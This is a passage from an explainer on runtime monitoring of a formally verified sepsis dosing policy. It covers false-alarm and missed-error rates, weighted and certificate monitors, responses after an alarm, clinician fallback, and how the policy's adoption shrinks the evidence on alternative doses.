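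The monitor's bets must be fair under every distribution that an interval model allows. A single table of estimates from records is almost certainly wrong somewhere, so an alarm about it would reveal nothing new. With intervals, an alarm is evidence that the assumption behind the robust guarantee has failed. In the earlier example, a fall in the chance of stabilising from 0.80 to 0.65 would stay within the interval of 0.59 to 0.93, so it would not count against the model. The guaranteed survival of 0.81 already allows for such a fall.

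Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 combinations of environment and model, with runs of 10,000 steps. When the model was right, false alarms stayed below 5 per cent. Among the runs in which a monitor given the true environment raised an alarm, their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent for a score-based monitor and 21.5 per cent for one that estimated each transition separately. The unit with 20 patients a month would need almost four years to observe 10,000 transitions, so a hospital should expect to miss more. The limit on false alarms does not limit missed errors, and the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model is right.

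### Differences that do not affect survival

A transition monitor may also raise an alarm about a harmless change. For example, if a laboratory changes how it measures creatinine, the pattern of patients' transitions between clusters may change while their chances of survival stay the same.

Henzinger and colleagues address this with a weighted monitor, which gives more influence to transitions that affect the verified property. In one of their two toy examples, the system never leaves a group of safe states, according to the model. The weighted monitor concentrates on departures from this group and detected the error sooner than the ordinary monitor. In the other example, it correctly ignored an error that did not affect the property. However, its intervals narrow more slowly than the ordinary monitor's.

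In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) monitor the safety certificate instead of the whole model. One such certificate is the ranking supermartingale described earlier, a number that must fall on average at every step. Their monitor checks a single run for statistical evidence that the certificate's condition has failed, and it again limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

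A similar check would suit sepsis. The model checker can compute the probability of survival from each state under the policy. A patient who moves from a state with a probability of 0.88 to one with 0.80 loses 0.08, and a move between states with equal probabilities counts as zero. If the model is right and doctors follow the policy, the gains and losses average zero. An average loss of 0.007 per step would add up over 11 steps to roughly the gap between survival probabilities of 0.875 and 0.80. When a doctor gives a dose other than the policy's, the monitor can compare the survival probability of the patient's next state with the average the model predicts for that dose.

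Detecting this loss would still take about 120 patients, because the sum of the gains and losses varies about as much as the final outcomes do. The main advantage is avoiding the three-month wait, but only for errors that show up before the record ends.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm does not identify the cause, so staff should first rule out ordinary faults, such as a change of units in a laboratory feed. If the model itself no longer fits, the hospital can hand dosing back to clinicians, restrict the policy, or rebuild the model and verify the policy again.

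Returning treatment decisions to clinicians could increase deaths even when the policy falls short of its promised survival rate. For example, a survival rate of 0.80 under the policy would be below the promised 0.875 but above the 0.77 that clinicians achieved in the ICU-Sepsis records. A hospital therefore needs a second monitor that compares survival under the policy with survival under usual care, preferably among current patients in units that do not use the policy. Lower survival than under usual care is a much stronger reason to stop the policy than a shortfall from the promised rate.

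The hospital could also withdraw the policy only for the states or doses that seem to have caused the alarm. With 713 clinical states, some will look bad by chance, so this choice needs its own test on later patients. The restricted policy is a new policy, and verifying it in the old model would rely on a table that the alarm gives reason to doubt.

Rebuilding the model takes far more data than triggering the alarm. The original table came from about 226,000 transitions, and the unit with 20 patients a month would need 85 years to collect that many. The unit would have to combine new records with old ones or pool data from many hospitals, and the new policy would need the same validation as the first.

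*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making this cycle continuous. The system would keep measuring how well its model fits, and when the safety margin became too small, it would collect more data, refine the model or explore the uncertain situations. The paper is a research agenda and has no experimental results. In intensive care, exploring uncertain situations would mean experimenting on patients.

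### The fallback is also a treatment

For the water tank, closing the valves is a proven fallback because the level then stays constant. Intensive care has no equivalent, because inaction also affects the patient. Keeping a vasopressor dose constant avoids the danger of stopping it suddenly, but the dose may be wrong an hour later if the patient's condition changes.

The safest arrangement is probably to leave the current infusion running, call a doctor and show no new recommendation until the doctor has reviewed the dose. This works only if a doctor is available overnight and has recent practice in choosing doses without the program. Before relying on this handover, the hospital should rehearse it and measure how long it takes.

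### When the policy changes its own evidence

As doctors adopt a policy, they use the alternatives less often, which leaves less data for checking the policy. Suppose doctors used to give dose A in 60 of every 100 visits to some state and dose B in the other 40. If the policy recommends A and doctors now follow it in 95 of 100 visits, they give B only five times, too few for a table rebuilt from those visits to count B as admissible. The ICU-Sepsis rule would then give B the same probabilities as A, even if B had become much better.

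The five patients who still receive B are also unusual, because their doctors had a reason to reject the advice. If that reason is missing from the records, the confounding is worse than before. A monitor cannot correct this, because it only has data on the results of doses that patients receive.

Keeping the older records preserves some evidence about B, but that evidence becomes less relevant as other care changes. Recording the doctor's choice before the recommendation appears, as in Jia and colleagues' workflow, shows how often doctors would still have chosen B, though not what would have happened if patients had received it. The best remedy is to keep some deliberate variation in the dose. If doctors consider both doses reasonable, the hospital could assign B in a randomly chosen tenth of visits, with the same ethical approval and consent as for a trial. Over 500 visits, that would provide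 about 50 uses of B independent of the patients' condition.
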